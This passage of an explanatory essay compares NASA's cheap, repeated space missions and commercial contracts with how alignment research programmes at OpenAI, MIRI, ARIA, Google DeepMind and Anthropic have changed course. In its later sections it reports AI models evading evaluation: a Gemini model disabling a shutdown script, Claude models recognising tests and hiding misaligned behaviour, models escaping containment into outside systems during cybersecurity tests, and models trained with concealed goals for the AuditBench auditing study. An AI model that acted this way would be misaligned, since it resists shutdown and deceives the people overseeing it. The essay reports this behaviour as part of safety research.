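| Those missions in 1999 alone | 1 of 5 worked (20%) |
| Successes for less than the price of the Cassini mission to Saturn | 10 |

*Faster and Cheaper, but Not Better* (Government Executive, 2000) reports that Goldin gave the Senate the figures in the first row. However, those figures include missions that NASA ran in the older way. Ward prefers the last row. He argues that NASA should count successes per dollar, because its money and time are limited but the number of attempts is not. If NASA could get ten successes for the price of one, he says, the number of failures that came with them shouldn't matter.

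That measure also has a weakness, because it counts a small satellite as one success, the same as Cassini, which studied Saturn and its moons for 13 years.

### Why the Mars missions failed

NASA lost two Mars spacecraft in late 1999. Mars Climate Orbiter flew too close to the planet because one team's software gave thruster data in imperial units and another team read them as metric. Mars Polar Lander disappeared during its descent. To save money, the project had left out equipment to send data on the way down, so investigators could identify only the most likely cause, an engine that shut off too early.

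An independent team traced both losses to management decisions. Dr. Dobb's' *Faster, Better, Cheaper* reports that NASA had fixed the cost, the schedule, the scientific requirements and the launch rocket, and had left too little margin in any of them. Managers who ran into trouble could therefore cut little except checks and tests. The historian Howard McCurdy, whom Ward quotes, found that projects went wrong when their leaders cut cost and time faster than they cut complexity. Goldin admitted that he had "pushed too hard".

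Ward thinks the cluster of failures in 1999 counts against the idea that the method was unsound from the start. The cluster is unlikely to be chance, because if six failures fell at random among 16 missions, the first ten would include one or none less than 1% of the time. Something probably changed, which fits Goldin's explanation that early success encouraged NASA to keep cutting until missions began to fail. But a manager watching only the success rate would not have seen the problem before then.

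### Science per dollar

Ari Koeppel and Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration, looked at scientific results instead. They studied 90 NASA science missions launched between 1994 and 2023 and counted papers with more than 100 citations. Universe Today's *Why NASA’s Cheapest Missions Produce the Least Science* describes the results. Nine missions costing less than $100 million and six costing between $100 million and $450 million returned no science. No mission costing more than $450 million failed.

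The missions under $100 million produced none of the highly cited papers in planetary science, 0.02% of those in astrophysics and 7.9% of those in heliophysics, the study of the Sun and its effects. We can't judge whether these missions were good value without knowing their share of the budget. For example, if they received only 3% of the heliophysics budget, 7.9% of the papers could be an excellent return.

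Koeppel and Dreier also compared results per dollar. According to AAU, an association of American universities, missions costing $250 million to $750 million did best. In *The Space Advocate*, Dreier (2026) puts the best range at $500 million to $1 billion and adds that it depends on the field. The exact range is uncertain, but both accounts favour mid-priced missions. NEAR cost too much to be in the study's cheapest group, so the findings are compatible with the early successes of the 1990s.

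The study covers only missions that NASA launched. It counts a cheap probe that crashes as a failure but leaves out an expensive mission that NASA cancels during design. This makes expensive missions look more successful than they were.

Suppose a large mission costs ten times as much as a small one and works 95% of the time, while the small one works 60% of the time. For the price of one large mission, NASA gets six successful small ones on average. Together they return more science if each is worth more than about 16% of a successful large mission (0.95 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.16). Small missions can often manage that. But if a scientific question requires a mirror or an instrument that won't fit on a small spacecraft, flying more small missions won't help answer it. A National Academies report on mission size similarly noted that different scientific goals have different requirements.

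### Paying companies for results

NASA's commercial cargo programme, which ran from 2006 to 2013, shared the cost of failure with private companies. The agency needed new spacecraft to supply the International Space Station after the Space Shuttle retired. Under its traditional contracts, NASA specified the design, supervised the work closely and paid the contractor's costs plus a fee. For the cargo programme, it set broad goals and agreed milestones with each company, with a fixed payment for each milestone. *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (Hackler, 2014) explains that NASA paid only after a company completed a milestone, and the company covered any overrun.

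NASA wanted at least two suppliers, partly because it expected some to fail. In August 2006 it offered up to $278 million to SpaceX, then a start-up, and $206 million to Rocketplane Kistler. Both companies also had to raise money themselves. NASA put financial milestones early in the schedule so that it could end an agreement before spending much.

Rocketplane Kistler's fourth milestone required it to raise $500 million from investors. By July 2007, two months after the original deadline, it had $300 million. NASA gave it a last chance, then ended the agreement on October 18 and opened a new competition four days later. Orbital Sciences, which hadn't reached the final round in 2006, won the remaining $170 million. SpaceX's capsule reached the station in May 2012 and Orbital's in September 2013.

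Rocketplane Kistler complained that investors had held back because NASA wouldn't promise to buy any flights, and the financial crisis was also beginning. The missed milestone was therefore little evidence about the quality of its rocket. But NASA had to decide whether to keep paying, and the company couldn't finish even a well-designed rocket without money.

The total price rose in 2010, when Congress approved another $300 million to reduce the risk of delay, bringing the programme to about $800 million. Each supplier later lost a cargo flight, Orbital in 2014 and SpaceX in 2015, but other spacecraft kept the station supplied.

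### What would NASA have paid for Falcon 9?

SpaceX developed its Falcon 9 rocket for about $390 million, including $90 million spent on the smaller Falcon 1. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) used a standard cost model to work out what the same rocket would have cost under different arrangements:

| Estimate | Assumed arrangement | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Original | NASA's usual approach | $3,977 million |
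| Original | A more commercial approach | $1,695 million |
| Revised | Costs plus a fee | $1,383 million |
| Revised | Fixed price | $443 million |

SpaceX was about three and a half times cheaper than the revised traditional estimate. Supporters of commercial contracts often quote the first row, where SpaceX is ten times cheaper, but that estimate came before NASA's staff visited the company, found that it was reusing more existing hardware than they had assumed, and corrected the model.

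Even that comparison is less informative than it looks. About half the difference between the two revised estimates arises because the fixed-price estimate excludes the contractor's fee, programme support and a reserve for problems. Much of the rest comes from assumptions that NASA's staff entered into the model, such as stable requirements and an efficient team, so the result isn't evidence that a fixed price produces those things. NASA also said it had not analysed in detail why SpaceX's actual costs were so much lower.

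Later fixed-price contracts have had mixed results. Boeing's Starliner crew capsule couldn't dock with the International Space Station on its first test flight because of a clock error, and it had thruster problems on its second, according to The Space Review. A study in the *Journal of Spacecraft and Rockets*, reported by Gizmodo, found that NASA's commercial partnerships were not necessarily more cost-effective than building spacecraft in-house.

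### Four shots at the Moon

NASA extended the approach to the Moon by paying companies to deliver its instruments on their own robotic landers. Four had flown by late 2026, and Foust (2026), in *Dodging bullets and firing blanks*, reports one full success:

| Lander | Company | Year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peregrine | Astrobotic | 2024 | Propulsion failed soon after launch, no landing attempt |
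| IM-1 | Intuitive Machines | 2024 | Landed but toppled over |
| Blue Ghost 1 | Firefly | 2025 | Fully successful |
| IM-2 | Intuitive Machines | 2025 | Toppled over and worked for less than a day |

NASA called its original policy "shots on goal", and accepted that some missions would fail. "Some" is too vague to test, but we can compare the results with specific success rates. If each lander had a 50% chance of success, NASA would get at most one success from four attempts 31% of the time, compared with less than 3% of the time if each had an 80% chance. The results so far are unsurprising for a programme that expected to lose half its landers, but poor for one that expected to lose a few. Toppled landers can also return some data, so counting only full successes understates what NASA received.

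The agency hoped to fly up to four more landers in 2026 but had launched none by late October. Blue Origin's first Blue Moon lander slipped to early 2027 after an explosion at its rocket's launch pad, and Firefly's Blue Ghost 2 and Intuitive Machines' IM-3 also slipped to 2027. In mid-November, Jspace News' *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (2026) still listed the remaining lander, Astrobotic's Griffin-1, for late 2026, though a NASA official's slides had given January 2027 as the earliest date. In early December, Firefly's 2025 landing was still the programme's only complete success, and the company had just passed a design review for a 2029 mission (Dinner, 2026, *Private Blue Ghost moon lander passes critical review ahead of 2029 launch*).

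NASA is becoming less tolerant of failure because it wants these landers to prepare the way for a Moon base. Its programme manager said in March 2026 that the policy was now "shots on goal and win the game". In June it awarded $600 million for four more landings, as Kovac (2026) reports in *NASA unveils four new missions to help make its ambitious moon base*. Losing equipment that a base needs is harder to tolerate than losing an experiment, because it may delay every mission that depends on that equipment. The landers might have to become much more reliable before NASA can use them to deliver it, and there have been few chances to improve them.

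### SpaceX against NASA

Ansar and Flyvbjerg (2022) make the broadest claim for repetition in *How to Solve Big Problems*. They compare bespoke projects, which are largely designed from scratch, with projects built on a platform, a basic design that an organisation reuses. Their data cover 203 space missions from 1963 to 2021, 181 by NASA and 22 by SpaceX. They found that SpaceX's approach was ten times cheaper and twice as fast, and almost eliminated cost overruns. An extract in Acquisition Talk's *SpaceX’s platform-based strategy beats bespoke requirements* (2022) gives SpaceX's average overrun as 10%.

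One objection is that SpaceX and NASA flew different kinds of missions. SpaceX mostly developed rockets and capsules and flew them to orbits near Earth, while NASA's missions included probes and telescopes with instruments that nobody had built before. A rocket company can launch the same design every week, but once a probe has mapped a planet, there is less reason to send an identical one.

The comparison also involves only one company, SpaceX, which researchers noticed because it had succeeded. Rocketplane Kistler, another commercial company, went bankrupt. SpaceX differed from NASA in its staffing, contracts, use of subcontractors and use of a platform, and data on two organisations can't separate the effects of these differences. The study is decent evidence that a good company can make repeated missions cheap, but it can't show how much NASA would save by repeating its own.

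Ars Technica's *I'll buy 10 of those* (2026) reports that NASA's science chief wants mass-produced satellites. The agency's science budget is about the same as in 2000 after inflation, but it now launches fewer telescopes and planetary missions.

### Webb and Mars Sample Return

The James Webb Space Telescope was very different from a mass-produced satellite. It needed a mirror 6.5 metres wide to study very faint, distant galaxies, and a sunshield the size of a tennis court to keep it cold. Both had to fold up to fit inside a rocket and then open in space. Webb operates about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, so astronauts couldn't go and repair it as they had repaired the Hubble telescope's optics.

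NASA's engineers counted 344 single points of failure on the Webb telescope, parts or steps with no backup whose failure could ruin the mission. If each had a 99.9% chance of working, and they failed independently, all 344 would work only 71% of the time. To raise that to 95%, each would need a failure rate of about one in 6,700. That explains why engineers spent years testing Webb, including about three months with the telescope in a giant cold vacuum chamber.

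The James Webb Space Telescope launched in December 2021 and works very well, but it went far over budget. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* gives Flyvbjerg's figure of 450%. According to National Academies reviewers, the cost growth affected NASA's astrophysics budget so much that the agency moved Webb into a separate programme. Other projects therefore bore part of the cost of making Webb reliable.

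Mars Sample Return had an equally demanding design and never launched. The Perseverance rover has been collecting rock samples on Mars since 2021. To bring them home, NASA and the European Space Agency planned to land another spacecraft, launch a rocket from Mars and have a third craft catch the samples in orbit, and every step had to work. The estimated cost rose to $11 billion, and NASA ended the effort in 2025, according to Smith (2026), in *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars*.

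A new NASA team will start looking for alternatives in January 2027. Its final report is due in the winter of 2027–28, according to *Mars Sample Return* (Anderson, 2026). The samples will keep in the meantime, so the money spent on collecting them isn't necessarily wasted. But China plans to launch its own sample-return mission in 2028.

The two cases show that an expensive mission can fail by using up the money for everything else, or by never flying. They don't prove that NASA should have flown many small missions instead. No set of small telescopes could have done Webb's work, and a half-finished sample-return mission brings nothing back.

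### Conditions for learning from failure

SpaceX's Falcon 1 rocket is a good example of repetition working. Its first three launches failed. On the third, in August 2008, leftover thrust pushed the first stage into the second just after they separated. Engineers lengthened the pause before separation, and the next rocket reached orbit eight weeks later. SpaceX barely survived each failure, but it could tell what had gone wrong and try again quickly.

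Repeating cheap missions works only when all three of these conditions hold. Engineers need the time between attempts to make repairs. Suppose a company's rocket has three hidden faults, any of which would destroy it, and each launch reveals only the fault that strikes first. If the company launches one rocket at a time and repairs the fault after each failure, the fourth launch succeeds. If it launches four copies on the same day, all four fail, and they may all reveal the same fault.

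NASA's cheap programmes met the conditions unevenly. The agency survived its losses in 1999, but Mars Polar Lander went silent, which made its failure much less informative. Opportunities to launch to Mars come only about every 26 months, so four attempts in sequence would take six and a half years. The lunar programme also has long gaps, with no landing attempt after March 2025 until at least mid-November 2026. A second attempt also doesn't always fix the problem revealed by the first. IM-1 and IM-2 flew a year apart, and both had trouble measuring their height above the ground, though for different reasons.

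In alignment, experiments on contained models come closest to Falcon 1. If a monitoring method misses a planted fault, the team loses some computing time but knows what the method should have found, and can change it and try again within days or weeks. A manager should expect many of these experiments to fail, and should worry if hardly any do. She should also keep complete records of what the model did, even if that means running fewer experiments, to avoid repeating the mistake made with Mars Polar Lander.

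Failures in these experiments are survivable only while containment holds. When Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, outsiders had to bear the consequences of a failure that would otherwise have been minor. Small models are also limited, as small telescopes are, so finding a fault that appears only in very capable models will take an expensive experiment.

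Releasing a system meets the conditions only if the developer can take it back. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can withdraw it after a fault appears, as long as someone notices in time and the harm is limited. It can't withdraw a model whose weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are already on thousands of other people's computers. It also can't count on another attempt after releasing a system that could escape human control. The developer then needs Webb's standard of reliability but has no equivalent of its list of 344 things to check, because some of the faults that matter may be ones nobody has thought of. It can still start with a smaller, reversible step, such as giving a few users limited access, but a good record there is evidence only about the situations those users create.

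## How have alignment programmes changed course so far?

Alignment research is young, but several well-known programmes have already abandoned or cut back their original work. Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the people who made them, and people tend to remember their own changes of mind as more orderly than they were. The main exception is OpenAI's Superalignment team, because people who knew its work talked to journalists.

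### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, check that the system was aligned, and then run it on a huge scale to do most of the remaining research.

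Such a plan needs a lot of computing power, and OpenAI promised the team 20% of what it had "secured to date", to use over the next four years. Some readers took this to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI would have in that period, which would be a much bigger promise. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year and the team received a fifth of the 2023 amount each year, its share of the total would be 20% in the first year but only 2.5% in the fourth, and about 5% over the whole period. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never allocated the promised computing power.

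The team's own research gave no obvious reason to stop. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised the training of GPT-4. On ordinary language tasks, GPT-4 ended up at about the level of GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor but below its full potential. The method worked much less well on the kind of data that developers use to train chatbots. These were reasonable early findings for a four-year programme, but they provided little evidence about whether its central plan would work, since nobody had yet built the automated researcher.

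The programme ended because its leaders fell out with the company. In November 2023 Sutskever and other board members dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team that week, ten months after announcing it, and moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He soon joined Anthropic to continue the work.

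In July 2023, Shapira argued in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* that OpenAI should pause rather than count on solving the alignment problem in time. OpenAI has not paused. It still does alignment research, and it gave $7.5 million to UK AISI's Alignment Project. When it announced the grant, OpenAI said that companies like itself are uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power.

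### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, took a very different approach. Its researchers thought that nobody could safely build a very powerful AI without first understanding mathematically what it means to reason and decide well. They asked, for example, how a system should make decisions when it is part of the world it is reasoning about. Their best-known result, from 2016, is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

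MIRI had a small staff and spent a few million dollars a year, but it kept working on this kind of theory for well over a decade. In 2017 it added a second line of research, which it kept mostly secret. In late 2020 Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that this newer effort had largely failed, because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as the main focus. Outsiders could not check this judgement because they had not seen the work.

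In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy would now come first, public communication second and research third. It said that alignment research, including its own, was going far too slowly to succeed before AI became dangerous, and that after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the public and governments were more willing to discuss the danger than it had expected. Its mathematical theory group left later in 2024. MIRI now argues for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI.

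The first reason depends on a forecast as much as on the research, because a theory that needs another 40 years is worth pursuing if there are 40 years left. Paul Christiano, who founded another alignment research group, argued in 2022 that Yudkowsky was much too sure of failure, and that researchers could learn a lot from weaker systems first.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group of Google DeepMind researchers changed direction. In a comment on the post, Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, regretted that so many people have given up on a fundamental science of intelligence. He thinks MIRI's older researchers at least know what they have abandoned, while younger ones may never learn that they could aim for it.

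### Safeguarded AI

*Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research. The programme's director, David Dalrymple ("davidad"), bet that AI systems could come with mathematical guarantees. Experts would write a formal model of part of the world, such as a power grid, and a precise specification of what must never happen to it. An AI system would propose a way to run the grid, with a proof that the proposal met the specification, and a small trusted program would check the proof.

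ARIA divided the work into three technical areas. The first would produce the language and tools for writing models and checking proofs, and ARIA (2024) opened it with a £3.5 million funding call. The second would develop AI that could use those tools, and the third would test the results in real industries. For the second area, ARIA planned a preliminary phase followed by a single grant of £18 million, nearly a third of the whole budget. Applicants had to show that they could do the research and that their governance would keep the organisation to its public purpose.

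ARIA never awarded the £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the last four or five frontier models had each been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary commercial models could soon do much of what the specialised AI was for, so a team dedicated to building it would add much less. Shortly before applications closed, he told two colleagues that he would probably select nobody. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple says it hadn't occurred to him that they could. They called the chief executive, who agreed to stop.

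The programme put its effort into the first technical area instead, and widened it from controlling physical systems to checking software, hardware and groups of AI agents. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall with a proof that it works, which would protect connections between systems such as water and radar. Nora Ammann, previously the programme's technical specialist, has since taken over as director and written a second version of its thesis. ARIA expects the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics.

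ARIA stopped at a point it had built in to judge the applicants, but its reason for stopping had nothing to do with them. The decision was also unusually easy because no team yet had staff whose jobs depended on the grant. A year later, stopping would have meant closing a new research organisation, which would have made escalation of commitment much more likely.

ARIA's interview mentions no one who wanted to continue with the original plan, but Andrew Dickson criticised the idea behind it in 2024. He argued that a proof covers only the formal model, and that nobody can model most real dangers accurately enough for the proof to mean much. This criticism applies less to a firewall than to a power grid, because engineers can specify far more completely what software should do. But the new plan relies on AI companies to train their models to use ARIA's tools. Dalrymple thinks they will want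 to, because a proof has to hold in every case and is therefore harder for a model to cheat on than a set of software tests.

### Google DeepMind's retreat from sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers have argued about their change of course more openly than any other group in alignment. Mechanistic interpretability, the field's most ambitious branch, aims to reverse-engineer models, as a programmer might recover source code from a finished program. The branch grew from a handful of people to hundreds in five years, according to Wiblin's introduction to an interview with Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team.

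For much of 2024 the DeepMind team worked on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that takes the list of numbers inside a model at some moment and rewrites it as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope each entry will correspond to one concept a person can recognise, such as "French text" or "flattery".

The team judged its autoencoders mainly by how accurately they could rebuild the original numbers from a given number of entries. It found designs that did better on this measure, but Nanda and colleagues now say they did not know what the improvement meant. A perfect score would have been very valuable but was never likely, and nobody could say how large an error was acceptable or what a slightly smaller error would make possible.

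In 2025 the DeepMind team reported how autoencoders performed on practical tasks. It had predicted that a detector built from an autoencoder's dictionary entries would handle unfamiliar data better than a simpler detector trained directly on the model's internal numbers, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing specific knowledge from a model. One outside group found them better at spotting personal information, though they did worse than the alternative on English-only text. They were good for exploring, when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for. The DeepMind team cut back its work on autoencoders because it thought they were not useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort.

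An example from Anthropic strengthened this view. The company's alignment tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, apparently because the model had become good at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team compared the model's internal activity on a single pair of contrasting prompts, extracted a pattern associated with recognising tests, and subtracted it. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern might have included something that caused bad behaviour directly, but they think this is unlikely. Years of work on autoencoders had not produced a better way to do this than this simple method.

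### Two-week trials

On December 1, 2025, the DeepMind team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. Each project now starts from a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help AGI go well, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are tested. Researchers then choose a proxy task, something they can measure on today's models that should indicate progress towards the goal. Examples include finding a goal that someone has hidden in a model and predicting which change to a prompt will stop a certain behaviour.

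Researchers can still follow their curiosity for a limited time, usually two weeks. If they haven't found a proxy task on which their discovery makes a difference by then, the team recommends at most one extension before dropping the idea. It also wants people to try simple methods first. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, reading its written reasoning, without examining its internals, was enough to show that two conflicting instructions had confused it. The researchers then told it clearly that shutting down took priority, and it complied every time.

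Nanda and colleagues attribute the change partly to disappointment with the ambitious research, their own and other people's, and partly to developments in AI. Recent models show behaviour worth studying that earlier models did not, such as apparent scheming, and dangerous systems may arrive within two to five years. The team wants most of its work to produce useful results within about ten years, but says it would favour quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away.

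The team's evidence against autoencoders is good because it comes from failed predictions. The evidence for two-week trials is much weaker. It consists of the team's experience and a few successful examples, with no comparison between groups that worked in different ways.

### Anthropic's target for 2027

Anthropic held on to the ambitious aim for longer. In an April 2025 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped that researchers would understand the inner workings of AI before models reached "an overwhelming level of power". He set the company the goal of being able to detect most model problems reliably through interpretability by 2027. Unlike the goals on Anthropic's later safety roadmap, this one had no published test of what would count as "most" or "reliably".

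One new method looked especially promising. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model. The first turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a written description, and the second tries to recover the numbers from that description alone. A more accurate recovery shows that the description contains more information. The training doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, but they became more informative as it went on. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

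In December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team was shifting from seeking a full account of how models work to research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The full account had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into words was going well. Demand had also grown because people investigating the recent cybersecurity incidents wanted to know what the models had been "thinking". OpenAI shared Anthropic's worry about written reasoning, and had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

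Anthropic now runs monitors based on these tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. That falls short of Amodei's goal for 2027, which is about to begin.

The two companies' new approaches are less alike than they look. In 2025 Lindsey told the DeepMind researchers that measurable tasks helped him with a final check but not much during the research, and that he was wary of concentrating on them. His team preferred to pick an interesting behaviour and experiment until they understood it. Nanda and colleagues accept that this worked for Lindsey's group, which they consider unusually good at exploratory research, but they don't recommend it to most people.

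### Would Newton have passed a two-week review?

Ngo's main objection to the DeepMind plan is that the most important discoveries rarely have a use anyone could have predicted. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to explain how a theory they had not yet invented would change the world. He also asks them to imagine the two considering only plans that would work within ten years.

The DeepMind team replies that this might well be true and that some researchers should work that way, though its members disagree about how many. But they think curiosity-driven work is already over-represented, because researchers enjoy it. They add that people can treat the end of the two weeks as a time to reconsider, and can return to the same hard problem with a different method.

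Some invented numbers show what the disagreement depends on. In half a year, a researcher could make 13 two-week attempts. If one in ten produces something useful, she would get 1.3 useful results on average. She could instead spend the half-year on one deep question with a 5% chance of a major discovery. That is the better choice only if a major discovery is worth more than 26 ordinary results (1.3 ÷ 0.05). Ngo presumably thinks it is worth far more than that. Those who disagree with him doubt that anyone can tell in advance which deep questions have even a 5% chance.

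Rohin Shah, also of Google DeepMind, answered Ngo that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements, and that methods such as monitoring a model's reasoning could make the difference between catastrophe and safety. Further discussion narrowed their disagreement. Ngo wants research that would let people know in advance that it had worked, while Shah thinks his team's methods might prevent a catastrophe even if no one could know beforehand that they would. If Shah is right, such methods are worth having, but a company would still lack good grounds for relying on them.

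*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a different criticism, that focusing on the measure displaces the understanding it was supposed to support. Its example is Anthropic's written descriptions of model activity. A reader can't trace which part of the activity produced a description, and the program that writes it can make things up. The post concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the score. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the DeepMind plan overall but similarly warns that the harder people work on a proxy task, the further it is likely to drift from the real goal.

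Nanda and colleagues had raised this danger. A lie detector that recognises only open admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now", could score very well and still miss every serious deception. They advise researchers to keep asking how the task might differ from the goal, and to replace the task when it does. They also argue that researchers needn't choose between understanding and scores, since a task can measure understanding. Someone who claims to know why a model behaves as it does should be able to predict what will happen when they change its input or internal activity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly used independent methods to check what their descriptions revealed about Claude.

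These replies are sound, but a team can't correct drift it hasn't noticed. The autoencoder researchers were experienced and cared about the goal, yet they spent months improving a number that gave them little information. However, practical tasks did expose the mistake.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, disagreed with Ngo. In a comment on the same post, he called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed the long dominance of mechanistic interpretability on the community's admiration for a few brilliant people. He had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of important safety problems, so his criticism is more than hindsight. But his prediction that the approach would disappoint may have been premature.

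### The neurons may have been readable all along

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons, the basic units of a network, seemed impossible to understand. The most famous example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own packs unrelated concepts into each one. If so, researchers can't understand the network by studying neurons directly, and have to separate the concepts first with something like an autoencoder.

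In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. He went back to InceptionV1, the image model used in much of the early research. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in the model's size or training data. He estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. Anthropic researchers reported in November that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

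testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, summarises a related finding from Goodfire. In language models that route each word to a few specialised parts, researchers could remove the weakest 92% of neuron activity and increase the model's error by only 2.9%. The post praises the work but points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to their unpublished designs.

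If Cammarata is right, the DeepMind results are weaker evidence about reverse-engineering than they seemed. They show that one tool was disappointing, and that tool may have been built to solve a problem that barely existed. Many teams had adopted the same explanation of the cat-and-car neuron, so an error in it could undermine all their projects, however different their autoencoders were.

There are good reasons for caution. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and his employer benefits if people believe that models are easy to read. Even if researchers knew what each neuron does, they could still be far from knowing what billions of them do together. And an explanation that works on ordinary text may fail on the rare inputs that make a model dangerous, which safety researchers most need to understand. Still, the older line of research is producing results, including some of the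 most encouraging only weeks before Anthropic moved away from it.

### Comparing the decisions

| Programme | Stopping rule published in advance | Main reason for the change | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | None, only a four-year deadline | Its leaders' break with the company | Staff in other OpenAI groups and at Anthropic |
| MIRI's theory | None | Slow progress and a forecast of too little time | Published theory, and researchers who left |
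| Safeguarded AI's second area | A selection between phases, based on the applicants | Faster AI progress than expected | The proof-checking tools |
| Autoencoders at Google DeepMind | None | Poor results on practical tasks | The team and its published autoencoders |
| Full reverse-engineering at Anthropic | None, only a goal for 2027 | Urgent safety problems and a more promising method | The team and some basic research |

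None of the five programmes had said publicly in advance what result would make it stop. Two had set dates, a much weaker commitment, and both changed course before the date arrived. The DeepMind team has since come closest to a real stopping rule with its two-week limit, though it applies this to individual projects and not to the new approach as a whole.

Only the DeepMind decision rested mainly on research results that outsiders could examine. MIRI's leaders acted on their own loss of hope, and ARIA acted on a forecast about other people's models. The end of Superalignment is hardly evidence that its research approach failed, just as Rocketplane Kistler's trouble with investors did not show that its rocket was flawed.

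In every case except perhaps Superalignment, people moved away from slow work partly because of the deadlines they expected. MIRI left mathematics for politics, ARIA stopped paying for AI that companies might build anyway, and the interpretability teams chose research that would produce useful results sooner. Each decision may be right for the organisation that made it, but they all depend on similar forecasts. If AI progress slows down, the field will have lost several years of the research that would then be most useful. These five cases also may not be typical, because most people change direction quietly, as Hendrycks remarked when he thanked Nanda for the post.

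When Los Alamos abandoned the plutonium gun, Oppenheimer kept the option of restarting the purification work open for a month. No alignment programme has announced a similar precaution. The DeepMind team came fairly close by accident, because it kept its people and released a large new set of autoencoders, Gemma Scope 2, three weeks after changing direction. To resume their earlier work, MIRI would have to hire a new theory group, and ARIA would have to run its competition again because it stopped before it had a team to keep.

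Other organisations have so far continued the abandoned lines of research. Leike took his agenda to Anthropic, and Cammarata, at Goodfire, published his results on neurons ten months after DeepMind's announcement. This works as long as several well-funded groups disagree about what is worth doing, but no one is responsible for noticing when the last group working on a line of research stops.

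## What milestones should an alignment programme set?

A programme that wants to know when to stop has to decide in advance which result would count and when it is due. Milestones can do this, but many of them only record that work has taken place. They fall into three kinds:

- A team meets a delivery milestone when something exists. For example, it might promise to release a tool for auditing AI models by June.
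- A team meets a learning milestone when it has answered a question, whatever the answer is. It might promise to find out by June whether the tool works on models trained to resist it.
- A decision milestone ties a result to an action. A funder might announce that she will stop paying for the tool if it finds fewer than half the faults in a set of test models by June.

A project can do well on one kind of milestone and badly on another. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open language model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and to avoid confessing it. An AI agent then investigated each model and had ten guesses at the behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. The tools all existed and ran, so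 their makers would have met any delivery milestone. But on the group of models hardest to audit, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. That result answers a useful question, but a funder who had demanded a ten-point improvement on those models would have stopped funding all the tools.

Delivery milestones still help with coordination, because other teams may be waiting for the tool, but they are a poor guide to whether the work deserves more money.

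### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Since February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy has required the company to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and government policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes these as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". In it, Anthropic promises to grade its own progress openly, and its regular risk reports must discuss any goal it misses.

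Only one of the goals carried the label "alignment". It was called "Upholding Claude's Constitution", after the public document that describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and it was due on October 1, 2026. The goal had several parts, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records the company's confidence in each of them and what happened:

| What Anthropic planned | Confidence | Result by October 19, 2026 |
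|---|---|---|
| Keep the public constitution in line with the one it trains models on | Moderate | Done, after the company clarified the deadline for updates in July |
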